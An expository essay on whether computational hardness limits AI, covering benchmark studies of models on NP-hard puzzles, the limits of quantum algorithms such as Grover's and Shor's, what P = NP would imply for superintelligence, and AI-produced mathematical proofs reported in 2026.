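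Adding a reliable tool to a language model doesn't make the whole system reliable. If the model leaves out a clash between two courses when it translates a timetabling problem for a solver, the solver can work correctly and still schedule both courses at the same time. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement means what the user intended. An assessment of the system therefore has to cover how the problem is translated and how the result is used, as well as the tool itself.

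*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) measured the benefit of letting models check and correct their answers as they worked. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 solved almost none of the logic puzzles when it had to answer directly, but 30% when it could check and revise. With extended reasoning, checking helped less, raising its score on 84 puzzles from 28.6% to 33.3%.

*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tested models that solve problems by writing programs. It paired NP-complete problems with similar ones in P, and reworded them to hide their textbook origins. For example, colouring a network with three colours is NP-complete, but colouring it with two is in P. All 12 models did worse on the NP-complete problems, averaging 35.4%, compared with 63.8% on those in P. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 68.4% and 94.4%.

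Giving the programs ten times as long to run raised accuracy on NP-complete problems only from 28.5% to 31.9%. Sayeedi and colleagues conclude that time limits were not the main problem. This is weak evidence on its own, because a program that tries every assignment can handle only about three more variables in ten times the time. Their breakdown of the failures is more convincing. Crashes were the most common kind, at 44.1%, and nearly half of them came from malformed or incomplete code. Much of the gap therefore reflects programming mistakes, which better models could avoid even if P ≠ NP.

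### Puzzles of increasing size

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on larger and larger puzzles without tools. Their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, which varied between models. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning. The paper interprets this as a sign of a fundamental limit.

One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A simple rule gives every move, so the puzzle isn't NP-hard. But N discs take 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so the answer for ten discs lists 1,023 moves.

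*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) blames the collapse on the length of these lists. Models often stopped early and wrote that this was to keep the answer from getting too long, although they could write a short program that solves the puzzle. But the comment accepts that most models failed before nine discs, with plenty of tokens left. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) split the puzzle into smaller parts, found that models still failed, and concluded that output length was not the only cause.

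Puzzles with short answers are a better test of this. A solution to a 3-SAT formula with 50 variables is just 50 values, yet GPT-5 did much worse on pairs of formulas this size than on pairs half as large. Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 2-SAT, which has two parts per clause and is in P, and GPT-5 did well up to 50 variables. The length of the answer can't explain this difference, but the length of the reasoning might, since most of GPT-5's runs on the larger 3-SAT formulas ran out of time.

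*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on increasingly difficult SAT, Sudoku and graph-colouring problems, and found that longer reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy. Models could describe the rules correctly and then break them, for example by repeating a number in a Sudoku row.

*LLM Complexity* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether problems with higher worst-case complexity, such as NP-hard ones, are harder for language models and so take more tokens. The study used five open-weight models and 12 problems, on lists of 10 to 100 items. The correlation between a problem's worst-case running time and the number of tokens a model used was never above about 0.21. With lists of 80 numbers, the model Nemotron-253B needed more tokens to reach 50% accuracy at sorting than at subset sum, the NP-hard problem of finding numbers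 in a list that add up to a given total. Wu and colleagues suggest that sorting is harder for models because the answer is long and one mistake can lead to others, while a good guess can often solve subset sum.

The problem size at which accuracy collapses also changes quickly from one model to the next. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below 40% on its longest logic problems, while the newer Gemini 3.1 stayed nearly perfect. The theorems about transformers apply equally to all four models, so they can't explain the difference in scores.

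## Whether quantum computers would solve NP-hard problems for AI

A quantum computer can, in a sense, check every possible assignment for a SAT problem in one step, but reading out the result gives only one assignment, usually a wrong one. It therefore can't solve SAT quickly just by checking all the assignments together, although people often describe it as a machine that tries every possible answer at once. If this method worked, P ≠ NP would be no obstacle to an AI that had a quantum computer, because the definitions of P and NP refer only to ordinary computers.

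### Amplitudes and measurement

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, has two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1, and the probability of each is the square of its amplitude's size. A set of n qubits has an amplitude for every string of n bits, so 100 qubits have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ amplitudes.

A quantum computer can try every assignment of a 100-variable formula by giving all 2¹⁰⁰ assignments the same amplitude and then running a program that checks the formula. This pairs each assignment with a result, but a measurement returns only one pair and destroys the rest. If a single assignment satisfies the formula, the chance of seeing it is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues, 1996) points out that an ordinary computer has the same chance if it guesses once.

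Quantum computers can do better than this because amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can be negative and cancel out. *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search* (Grover, 1996) describes a quantum version of a coin toss. It turns a 0 into amplitudes of 1/√2 for 0 and 1/√2 for 1, and a 1 into amplitudes of 1/√2 for 0 and −1/√2 for 1. Tossing an ordinary coin twice still gives a random result, but applying the quantum toss twice to a 0 always gives 0, because the two ways of reaching 1 have amplitudes of ½ and −½, which cancel.

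A useful quantum algorithm uses interference to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up, even though the right answers aren't known in advance. Nobody has found a way to do this quickly for NP-complete problems.

### What quantum computers can solve in polynomial time

BQP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with at most a one-third chance of error on any input. Repeating the computation and taking the majority answer can make the chance of error arbitrarily small.

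| Statement | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| BQP contains P | Proved | A quantum computer can run any ordinary program with little slowdown |
| PSPACE contains BQP | Proved | An ordinary computer can add up the contributions to an amplitude one at a time, reusing its memory |
| BQP contains problems outside P | Believed | Quantum computers can factor large numbers quickly, and nobody knows how to do so on an ordinary computer |
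| BQP contains problems outside NP | Believed | It does when programs can consult a certain oracle |
| BQP contains no NP-complete problem | Believed | Decades of attempts have failed |

Ran Raz and Avishay Tal proved the oracle result in 2018, confirming a conjecture of Aaronson's. They showed that, with their oracle, BQP contains problems outside the hierarchy of classes that starts with P and NP.

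A proof that quantum computers can't solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time would also prove P ≠ NP, because quantum computers can do everything that ordinary ones can. But a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't by itself show that quantum computers can't solve these problems in polynomial time, so the argument against superintelligence relies on the NP Hardness Assumption and not just on P ≠ NP.

### Grover's search

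Lov Grover's algorithm uses interference to search through a list. Take the earlier formula with three variables, and add two clauses so that only one of its eight assignments satisfies it. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It gives all eight assignments the same amplitude, 1/√8, or about 0.354.
2. It checks the formula and reverses the sign of the satisfying assignment's amplitude, which becomes −0.354. The probabilities are still equal.
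3. It reflects every amplitude about the average, so that an amplitude 0.1 below the average becomes 0.1 above it. The average is now about 0.265, so the satisfying assignment's amplitude rises to 0.884 and the others fall to 0.177.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 the right number of times, and then measures.

| Rounds | Amplitude of the solution | Amplitude of each other assignment | Chance of measuring the solution |
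|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 0.884 | 0.177 | 78% |
| 2 | 0.972 | −0.088 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.575 | −0.309 | 33% |

A third round makes the result worse, so the algorithm has to stop at the right time. With n variables and one solution, the best number of rounds is about (π/4) × √(2ⁿ). For 100 variables, that is about 9 × 10¹⁴ rounds, which would take 28 years at a million rounds a second. Checking the assignments one by one at the same speed would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ years. The quantum algorithm's time still grows exponentially, and another 20 variables would multiply the 28 years by about 1,000.

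A million rounds a second is also optimistic, because each round has to check the whole formula. *From Leaves to Clusters* (2026) presents circuits for random formulas with 80 variables and seven parts per clause. The full search would need about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ successive layers of operations, or more than 300,000 per round. At a million layers a second, it would take about 8,600 years.

Grover's algorithm is slower than the best ordinary methods for 3-SAT. Uwe Schöning's 1999 algorithm starts from a random assignment, repeatedly changes a variable in a false clause, and restarts if it doesn't soon succeed. It needs roughly 1.334ⁿ attempts, while Grover's algorithm needs about 1.414ⁿ rounds. For 100 variables, that is about 3 × 10¹² attempts against 9 × 10¹⁴ rounds. Applying Grover's method to Schöning's random choices reduces the number to roughly 1.155ⁿ, which is still exponential.

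### The limit on unstructured search

No quantum algorithm that can only test candidates can search much faster than Grover's. Suppose a black box marks at most one string of n bits, and an algorithm can only query the box to check whether a given string is marked. After k queries, an ordinary computer has found the marked string with probability k/2ⁿ. Bennett and colleagues show that a quantum computer can raise this to about 4k²/2ⁿ, as long as k is small compared with √(2ⁿ). A thousand quantum queries then give about the same chance of success as four million ordinary ones, which is still tiny when there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidates.

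Bennett and colleagues also prove that this quadratic speedup is essentially the best possible. To detect a marked string, the computer must end up in a noticeably different state from the one it would reach if no string were marked. Each question contributes to that difference only in proportion to the marked string's amplitude. Since the algorithm doesn't know which string is marked, it has to spread its amplitude over all 2ⁿ strings, giving each about 1/√(2ⁿ). It therefore takes about √(2ⁿ) questions for the small changes to add up to a noticeable one.

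The bound doesn't prove that NP-complete problems lie outside BQP, because an algorithm can read a formula's clauses instead of treating the formula as a black box. The same bound would apply to 2-SAT if an algorithm could only test assignments, yet 2-SAT is in P because an ordinary computer can quickly work out the answer from the clauses. Bennett and colleagues stress that their theorem rules out only black-box methods.

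The survey *Theory of quantum computation* gives the bound on black-box search as one reason to believe that quantum computers can't solve NP-complete problems quickly, since many theorists think these problems are essentially unstructured searches. But 3-SAT has some structure, and Schöning's algorithm exploits it by using the clauses to guide its search. That algorithm still doesn't run in polynomial time, and decades of work on quantum algorithms haven't produced a fast one for any NP-complete problem. This failure is better evidence of the limits of quantum computers than the analogy with a black box.

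### Why factoring is different

In 1994 Peter Shor found a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for splitting a whole number into its prime factors. It works by finding a repeating pattern. For example, to factor 15, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, repeating in that order. Because the pattern repeats every four steps, 7⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15. It also equals (7² − 1) × (7² + 1), or 48 × 50. The number 48 shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50 shares the factor 5.

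For a number with hundreds of digits, the pattern can be far too long for an ordinary computer to find by listing remainders. A quantum computer can prepare many powers together and apply a Fourier transform. Amplitudes that don't match the length of the pattern then nearly cancel, so a measurement gives a strong clue to the length. A large enough quantum computer could use this method to break RSA encryption.

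Factoring is probably not NP-complete, so Shor's algorithm doesn't show that quantum computers can solve NP-complete problems. The yes-or-no version of factoring asks whether a number has a factor between 1 and some limit. Either answer has a short proof, which is the factor itself for yes and the full list of prime factors for no. If an NP-complete problem also had short proofs of both answers, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof that it was unsatisfiable, which most theorists doubt.

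Having short proofs for both "yes" and "no" answers isn't enough to make a problem easy for a quantum computer. Bennett and colleagues proved that, with a certain kind of random oracle, some problems with such proofs take a quantum computer at least about 2^(n/3) steps. Shor's algorithm relies on a repeating pattern in factoring, and nobody has found anything similar in SAT.

### Speedups on random inputs

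Only a tiny fraction of long sequences repeat in the way Shor's algorithm requires. In 2009, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made a conjecture that would explain why large quantum speedups on yes-or-no questions seem to need such special inputs. Turturean (2026) proved it in November in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, using a non-public Anthropic model and software developed at the startup Physical Superintelligence. The proof checker Lean has verified the result.

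The theorem concerns algorithms that answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of bits by looking up some of the bits. A quantum algorithm can look up many bits in a single query, with a different amplitude for each. If it makes T queries, then for most strings an ordinary algorithm can estimate the quantum algorithm's chance of answering "yes" using a number of queries polynomial in T.

The quantum algorithm's chance of answering "yes" after T queries is always a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T. For example, one quantum query is enough to tell whether two bits x and y differ, and the corresponding polynomial is x + y − 2xy. According to the conjecture, if such a polynomial varies substantially from string to string, at least one bit has a substantial influence on it. An ordinary algorithm could then look up the most influential bit, put its value into the polynomial, and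 repeat until the remaining bits hardly matter.

Turturean gives an explicit bound on the number of queries this takes. If the quantum algorithm makes 100 queries and the estimate must be within 0.1 on at least 90% of strings, the bound is about 7 × 10⁴² queries. The theorem rules out an exponential advantage, but a bound this large doesn't provide a practical way to simulate a quantum computer.

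Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026) soon simplified the proof in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*. They proved an equivalent version of the conjecture, with a bound that grows as the sixth power of the number of quantum queries. They had worked on this approach for four months with help from ChatGPT, but lacked an inequality that Turturean's proof supplied.

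The computer scientist Pedro Domingos wrote on X that the proof meant "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, replied that it rules out only a kind of speedup that he and most of his colleagues already doubted. The proof doesn't affect Shor's algorithm, whose inputs are far from random, or the simulation of physics and chemistry, which generally doesn't work by looking up bits.

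The theorem also doesn't cover search problems, where the task is to find an answer rather than say yes or no. In *Verifiable Quantum Advantage without Structure* (2022), Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry described the problem of searching an error-correcting code, a set of strings that differ from one another in many places, for a string whose every symbol passes a random test. Blanc, Docter and colleagues note in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (2026) that a quantum algorithm needs polynomially many queries to find one, while every ordinary algorithm needs exponentially many.

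A fast yes-or-no algorithm for SAT can be used to find a satisfying assignment, one variable at a time. Yamakawa and Zhandry's quantum algorithm instead produces a whole answer at once. The problem it solves is an exception to the rule that quantum speedups need special inputs, but that problem isn't known to be NP-hard, and nobody has found a way to use the algorithm to solve SAT.

### Optimization

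Quantum computers might still find better approximate answers than ordinary ones, or solve some practical instances faster. Researchers have concentrated on three methods.

Quantum annealing starts with a physical system in its lowest-energy state and slowly changes the forces on it until the lowest-energy state represents the best answer to a problem. If the change is slow enough, the system stays in its lowest-energy state. On hard instances, though, the time this takes can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The quantum approximate optimization algorithm, or QAOA, breaks a similar process into separate steps and uses an ordinary computer to adjust their settings.

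*Quantum Decoding Algorithms* (Ljubas and Byrnes, 2026) reports that annealing has not shown a broad advantage that lasts as practical problems grow. It has succeeded mostly on problems that researchers chose or constructed to suit it. QAOA has shown better scaling on a few structured problems, such as arranging a sequence of +1s and −1s so that it matches shifted copies of itself as little as possible.

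The third method, decoded quantum interferometry (DQI), has stronger mathematical support. Its best-known application is fitting a polynomial to a set of targets. In an example from Ljubas and Byrnes, all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 7. Each of the inputs 1 to 6 has two acceptable outputs, and the polynomial can have no power higher than y². The polynomial 1 + 5y + 5y² gives an acceptable output for five of the six inputs, and no allowed polynomial does so for all six. A computer can check all 343 candidates here, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of coefficients.

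DQI uses a Fourier transform to give larger amplitudes to polynomials that hit more targets. To prepare these amplitudes, it has to correct the errors in a garbled message. DQI works well for polynomial fitting because the messages belong to a well-understood code with a fast method for correcting errors.

*A provable quantum advantage for approximate optimization via decoded quantum interferometry* (Kramer, Gil-Fuster and colleagues, October 2026) proves that DQI beats every efficient ordinary algorithm on a version of this problem. Each target accepts a random half of the possible values, and an algorithm can find out whether a value is acceptable only by querying an oracle. Suppose an ordinary algorithm can choose a polynomial that hits any 30% of the targets. It will hit about half of the others by luck, for a total of about 65%. The paper proves that any ordinary algorithm needs more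 than polynomially many queries to reliably beat this by a fixed margin. DQI hits about 86% on average.

The oracle is essential to their proof. In the ordinary version of polynomial fitting, the acceptable values are listed in full, and a better classical algorithm might exist. Kramer and colleagues also cite several results that limit DQI. One shows that DQI has no advantage on large instances of the relevant Max-Cut problems. In another study, classical random-sampling programs matched DQI's scores on fairly large polynomial-fitting problems, though their running time appeared to grow exponentially.

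The limits on approximation from the PCP theorem and the Unique Games Conjecture also apply to quantum computers, unless quantum computers can solve NP-complete problems quickly. For example, if the conjecture is true, a fast quantum algorithm that guaranteed more than 0.878 of the best possible cut on every Max-Cut instance would give a fast quantum algorithm for every problem in NP. DQI avoids these limits by working on problems with a particular algebraic structure. It is not yet clear how many practical problems have that structure.

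### The cost of correcting errors

Qubits are fragile, so a long quantum computation has to detect and correct errors constantly, which makes each operation much slower. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) estimates that one basic logical operation would take about 170 microseconds on a superconducting quantum computer. An ordinary processor can do several hundred thousand operations in that time.

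Slow quantum operations matter most for quadratic speedups such as Grover's, in which a quantum computer needs M steps where an ordinary computer needs M². If a quantum step takes time q and an ordinary step takes time c, the quantum computer is faster only on problems that take it longer than q²/c. In Babbush and colleagues' most favourable example, q is 17 milliseconds and c is 33 nanoseconds, so the break-even time against a single processor core is 2.4 hours. If 3,000 processors share the ordinary computation, it rises to nearly a year.

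A more realistic example is a quantum version of simulated annealing, a common optimization method that makes random changes and accepts bad ones less often as it runs. The break-even time is 320 days against one core and about 2,600 years against 3,000 cores. Making quantum operations ten times faster would divide the 2,600 years by 100, which still leaves 26 years. With a larger quantum speedup, where the ordinary computer needed M⁴ steps instead of M², the break-even time in the favourable example would fall from 2.4 hours to less than two seconds.

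Brehm and Weggemans (2024), in *Assessing fault-tolerant quantum advantage for k-SAT with structure*, tested how these overheads would affect SAT. They compared a leading clause-learning solver with Grover's algorithm and quantum backtracking, which speeds up a search that abandons partial assignments as soon as they break a clause. The quantum running times are estimates, since no quantum computer can yet run these searches at a useful size. The formulas were random, but some had structure added to imitate industrial formulas. The table gives the growth rate s for formulas with 11 parts per clause, where the running time for n variables grows as 2^(sn).

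| Method | s with much structure | s with no structure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary solver | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Quantum backtracking, detecting a solution | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Quantum backtracking, finding a solution | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Grover's algorithm | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Structure in a formula helps the ordinary solver a great deal but doesn't help Grover's algorithm. With a time limit of one day, only Grover's algorithm had any chance of beating the ordinary solver, and only if the formula had almost no structure and the quantum computer carried out many operations in parallel. Brehm and Weggemans used a deliberately simple backtracking method, and a better one might narrow the gap. But their results suggest that Grover's algorithm would help least with the formulas engineers usually need to solve.

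The same problem arises in bitcoin mining, which is close to a pure black-box search. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) finds that ordinary hardware is still faster and cheaper than quantum computers once error correction is included.

The overhead of error correction may fall sharply. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (2026) describes newer codes that need fewer physical qubits for each reliable one, and suggests that machine learning could help design codes that also run orders of magnitude faster. Such progress could make some quadratic speedups worthwhile, but it wouldn't make them exponential.

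### Quantum computers and superintelligence

Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, argue against some writers' expectation that quantum computers will help bring about superintelligence. They mainly dispute the belief that quantum computers could perform "hypercomputation", which means solving problems that no ordinary computer could solve even with unlimited time. They argue that a finite region of space can hold only a finite amount of information, and that measurement reveals only a little of what a quantum state contains. They also see no evidence that general intelligence depends on quantum effects, or that speeding up existing AI algorithms would produce it.

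Grabowska and Gunia are right that quantum computers can't perform hypercomputation. An ordinary computer can simulate any quantum computer by keeping track of all its amplitudes, so quantum computers can solve only the same problems, though sometimes much faster. But Bostrom's definition doesn't require a superintelligence to solve problems that no computer can solve, so ruling out hypercomputation doesn't rule out superintelligence. They show at most that quantum computers offer no special route to superintelligence.

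Their doubts about existing AI methods are less well supported. Since they wrote, AI systems running on ordinary chips have proved VP ≠ VNP and the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. This shows that AI can do advanced research without quantum hardware, though not that the same methods will lead to superintelligence.

Quantum computers could be most useful to AI as scientific instruments. The state of 300 interacting particles, each with two possible states, has 2³⁰⁰ amplitudes, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An ordinary computer can't store them all, so it has to rely on approximations that fail for some materials. A quantum computer can represent the particles with 300 qubits and calculate how they change over time in a polynomial number of steps. Babbush and colleagues list such simulation, along with factoring, among the most compelling uses of quantum computers,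 because the exponential speedup over known ordinary methods quickly makes up for the time that error correction adds.

Simulating a given material is a different task from finding the best material or finding a given material's lowest-energy state, either of which can be NP-hard. An AI system would still have to decide which molecules to try, but it could use a quantum computer to test them or to produce training data for a faster approximate model. AlphaFold learned from measured protein structures, and a quantum computer might provide similar data for catalysts or superconductors that nobody has yet made.

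## What would follow if P equalled NP

Some people claim the converse, that P = NP would bring about superintelligence. According to *Things We Did Not Know How to Compute* (2023), a post on a theory blog, P = NP would in principle let AI solve almost any hard problem whose answers people can verify, which would make AI "immensely powerful". In practice, this would depend on how fast the algorithm for solving NP problems was, and on how many important problems have answers that a computer can check.

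### Gödel's letter

The idea is older than the P versus NP question. Gödel (1956), in the letter *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a logical formula has a proof of n symbols. No program can decide for every formula whether a proof exists at all. If the length is fixed, a machine can try every possible text of that length, but with 50 different symbols there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 symbols.

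Gödel wondered whether the best machine needs only about n or n² steps to determine whether a statement has a proof of length n. If so, machines could take over all of mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, "apart from formulating the axioms". A mathematician would choose n so large that if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking about the problem further. Gödel considered such a fast machine entirely possible because he knew of no way to show that it would need more than about n steps, and mathematicians had already found equally large reductions in the number of steps for other problems.

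Scientific American's *Searching for Easy Answers to Hard Computational Questions* reports that von Neumann died within a year without answering Gödel's letter. The letter came to light only around 1989. Urquhart's *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* says it contains what can be seen as the first formulation of P versus NP.

P = NP would guarantee less than Gödel hoped for. His problem is NP-complete, so if P = NP, the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of n. That power could be much higher than 2. Wigderson (2009), in *Knowledge, Creativity and P versus NP*, estimates that Andrew Wiles's 200-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem might fill 20,000 pages if fully formalized. At 3,000 symbols a page, that is 60 million symbols. The table shows how long a computer running 10¹⁸ steps per second would take to find a proof of this length.

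| Steps needed | Time |
|---|---|
| n² | 4 milliseconds |
| n³ | 2.5 days |
| n⁴ | 400,000 years |

### Creativity as search

Avi Wigderson, a complexity theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study, extends Gödel's idea to almost everything people try to discover. He argues that people can usually recognize a good answer to a question they study seriously. Mathematicians check proofs, engineers test designs, and physicists compare theories with data. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider had to write programs to recognize new knowledge, because the collider produces billions of collisions a second and fewer than one in a million reveals anything new.

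If a program can quickly recognize a good answer, finding one is a search problem in NP. If P equalled NP, there would be short programs that quickly find a proof of a given statement within a page limit, a design that meets given constraints, or a theory that fits a set of measurements, whenever one exists. Wigderson therefore treats P versus NP as the mathematical form of the question "Can creativity be automated?"

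He thinks the answer is probably no, partly because people find it hard to believe that a mindless robot could produce discoveries like relativity and evolution in quick succession. In *Opinion 76*, the mathematician Doron Zeilberger had already dismissed an earlier version of this argument as human chauvinism. A reply on the blog *in theory*, *Zeilberger on why P differs from NP* (2006), agreed that algorithms would eventually be more creative than people, but pointed out that the argument doesn't depend on who does the creating, because making something good seems to take far more effort than appreciating it, for algorithms as well as people.

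The reply is a good defence of P ≠ NP, but it weakens the link between P versus NP and superintelligence. Wigderson says he is asking about "complete, universal creativity", the ability to find every answer that a program could recognize. A machine could be far more creative than any person without that ability.

### Learning by finding the smallest circuit

Fortnow imagines a world with a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems in his popular book *The Golden Ticket* (2013), and more briefly in his 2009 survey, *The Status of the P Versus NP Problem*. In the survey, transport runs on the best possible schedules, factories waste less, and computers understand images and speech almost perfectly. Fortnow writes that these gains would make the Internet look like "a footnote in history".

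A fast SAT algorithm could find the best plan through a series of yes-or-no checks. To find the shortest delivery route, for example, a program could first check whether any route is under 1,000 kilometres. If one is, it would try 500, and if not, a larger number. Twenty such checks are enough to pick out one length from a million. The same method would find the shortest proof of a theorem.

Fortnow's predictions about vision and language rely on using this kind of search to learn from data. Suppose a machine has three switches and a lamp, and someone has tried five of the eight possible settings:

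| A | B | C | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | on | on |
| off | on | on | on |
| on | off | off | off |
| off | on | off | off |
| off | off | on | off |

A program could look for the smallest circuit of AND and OR gates that gives these results:

1. It chooses a number of gates, starting with one.
2. It writes a logical formula with variables for what each gate does, where its two inputs come from, and what it outputs in each row of the table.
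3. It adds clauses that make each output follow from the gate's inputs and make the last gate agree with the lamp.
4. It runs the SAT algorithm. If the formula is unsatisfiable, it adds a gate and starts again. Otherwise it finds a satisfying assignment, which describes the circuit.

No single gate fits the table. The only two-gate circuit that fits is "(A or B) and C", which predicts that the lamp will be off when only A and B are on. The rule "at least two switches are on" also fits, but it takes four gates and predicts that the lamp will be on. The program chooses the smaller circuit, following Occam's razor, but its prediction may be wrong.

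A rule that fits enough data is very unlikely to be seriously wrong. Suppose a rule that takes 1,000 bits to write down fits 71,000 random examples. Any given rule that is wrong more than 1% of the time has less than about a 1 in 10³⁰⁹ chance of fitting them all. There are only about 10³⁰¹ rules of that length, so the chance that even one of the bad ones fits is less than one in 100 million. This calculation needs no assumption about the subject, but the examples must come from the same source as the cases the rule will later have to predict.

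### Levin's universal search

If P = NP, computer scientists already have a polynomial-time method for finding satisfying assignments. Levin described it in 1973, in the same paper as his work on NP-completeness. It works as follows:

1. It runs every possible program on the formula, switching between them so that a program of L bits gets at most about one step in every 2ᴸ.
2. Whenever a program outputs an assignment, it checks whether the assignment satisfies the formula.
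3. It stops when one does.

If P = NP, some program finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time. Levin's search takes roughly 2ᴸ times as long as that program, where L is the program's length in bits, plus the time for checking. Since L is the same for every formula, the total time is still polynomial. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, the search never stops, because no program can output one.

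The factor 2ᴸ, where L is the length of the fast program in bits, makes Levin's search useless in practice. Even if the program were only 100 bits long, about 12 characters, and finished in a single step, the search would take 40,000 years at 10¹⁸ steps per second. For a program of 1,000 bits, the factor is about 10³⁰¹.

A proof that P = NP might therefore change nothing in practice. It could establish that Levin's search runs in polynomial time without identifying the program that makes it do so. Michael Fellows and Michael Langston proved something similar in 1988. They showed that a polynomial-time algorithm exists for deciding whether a network can be laid out in space without any of its loops forming a knot. Nobody at the time knew any algorithm for this problem, fast or slow. The algorithm compares the network with a finite list of forbidden patterns, but the proof doesn't specify them.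 The computer scientist Donald Knuth has suggested that P might equal NP in the same way, with a polynomial-time algorithm that exists but that nobody knows.

Even an explicit algorithm might be too slow to be useful. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis included an explicit algorithm, but Szeider calculated that it performs an exhaustive search on every input small enough for any computer to hold. Fortnow predicted on the Computational Complexity blog that no version of the algorithm will ever beat clause learning.

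### Goals that a program can't check

Suppose instead that someone found an algorithm that solved SAT in about n² steps. It would be extremely useful, but only for problems stated precisely enough that a program could quickly check a proposed answer. A program can quickly check whether a molecule has a given weight, but finding out whether it cures a disease takes a clinical trial. Wigderson accepts that scientists' criteria for recognizing a discovery are often informal and differ between fields, but he expects that a proof of P = NP would lead people to put much more effort into turning those criteria into programs.

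The algorithm could help by learning a checker from past examples. Fully formal proofs are usually very long, so Fortnow's survey suggests learning to recognize valid proofs as mathematicians normally write them, then searching for one under 100 pages. But the guarantee for learned rules covers only new examples from the same source as the data, in this case mathematicians trying to write correct proofs. A search could return any text that the checker accepted, including nonsense that no mathematician would write.

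Drug discovery has the same problem on a larger scale. Chemists often estimate that there are about 10⁶⁰ possible drug-like molecules. If a learned checker wrongly approved one in a billion of them, it would approve 10⁵¹ useless molecules, and a search could easily return one of those instead of a cure. Researchers could test the result, add it to the data and search again, but each round would take as long as the experiment.

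Some subjects also have too little data, and a faster algorithm can't supply more. Historians have records of only a few dozen great-power wars, and a 1,000-bit rule that fits all of them might still be useless for predicting the next one.

A practical algorithm for NP-complete problems would probably be enough for engineers to build a superintelligence. They could use it to train a system in human skills from the vast amounts of text and video available, and to search directly for better answers than any human's in mathematics, programming and chip design. They would still have to supply the data and the goals, and decide how the system should act on its answers. P = NP alone would not guarantee any of this, including an algorithm fast enough to use.

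### Plans that would stay out of reach

Some planning problems would stay hard even with a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. A plan for moving 100 discs in the Tower of Hanoi has about 10³⁰ moves, so writing it down would take too long. Planning against an opponent is harder for another reason.

Suppose a firm wants a delivery network so good that no rival could design a better one in response. To check a proposed network, the firm has to rule out every possible response, which may itself be NP-hard. If P = NP, this check becomes fast, so the firm's whole problem moves into NP and is fast to solve too. The same argument works for any fixed number of further responses, but each one can square the running time. If one layer takes n² steps, ten layers could take n¹⁰²⁴.

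| Planning problem | If P = NP |
|---|---|
| Find a fairly short plan when every action has a known result | Fast |
| Allow for a fixed number of responses by an opponent | Polynomial, but the exponent can grow with each response |
| Allow for a number of responses that grows with the problem | Unknown, because P might still differ from PSPACE |
| Play n × n chess perfectly without the fifty-move rule | Provably not in polynomial time |
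| Plan with random results, no feedback and no time limit | No program can do it in general |

Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no program can always decide whether some plan has more than a given chance of success.

P = NP would therefore not make a machine all-powerful, though a machine could plan better than people without solving these problems in general.

### Mathematical discovery without P = NP

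In 2026, AI systems answered many yes-or-no questions of the kind Gödel had in mind, without a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems. In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, Gasarch (2026) recalls telling Fortnow on 1 September that he would write about AI and mathematics once AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem, which they agreed might take a while. A week later, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Millennium Prize Problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

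In May, Gasarch suggested that AI results of this kind might stay rare, because an impressive early one was a counterexample that used known mathematics. By September he had changed his mind, because OpenAI had solved ten more open problems in August and he suspected that 99% of all theorems use only known mathematics anyway.

In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. Fortnow notes that this was under 10% of the problems it had tried, so it had tried more than 3,700. Proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP followed in November. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Riemann proof takes up 17.4 million lines of Lean code. He adds that no AI result with a Lean proof had yet needed a retraction, although several without a Lean proof had.

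The counts show that machines can make major discoveries, but neither Fortnow nor Aaronson reports how much computation or money these proofs took, so we can't compare the cost with that of paying mathematicians.

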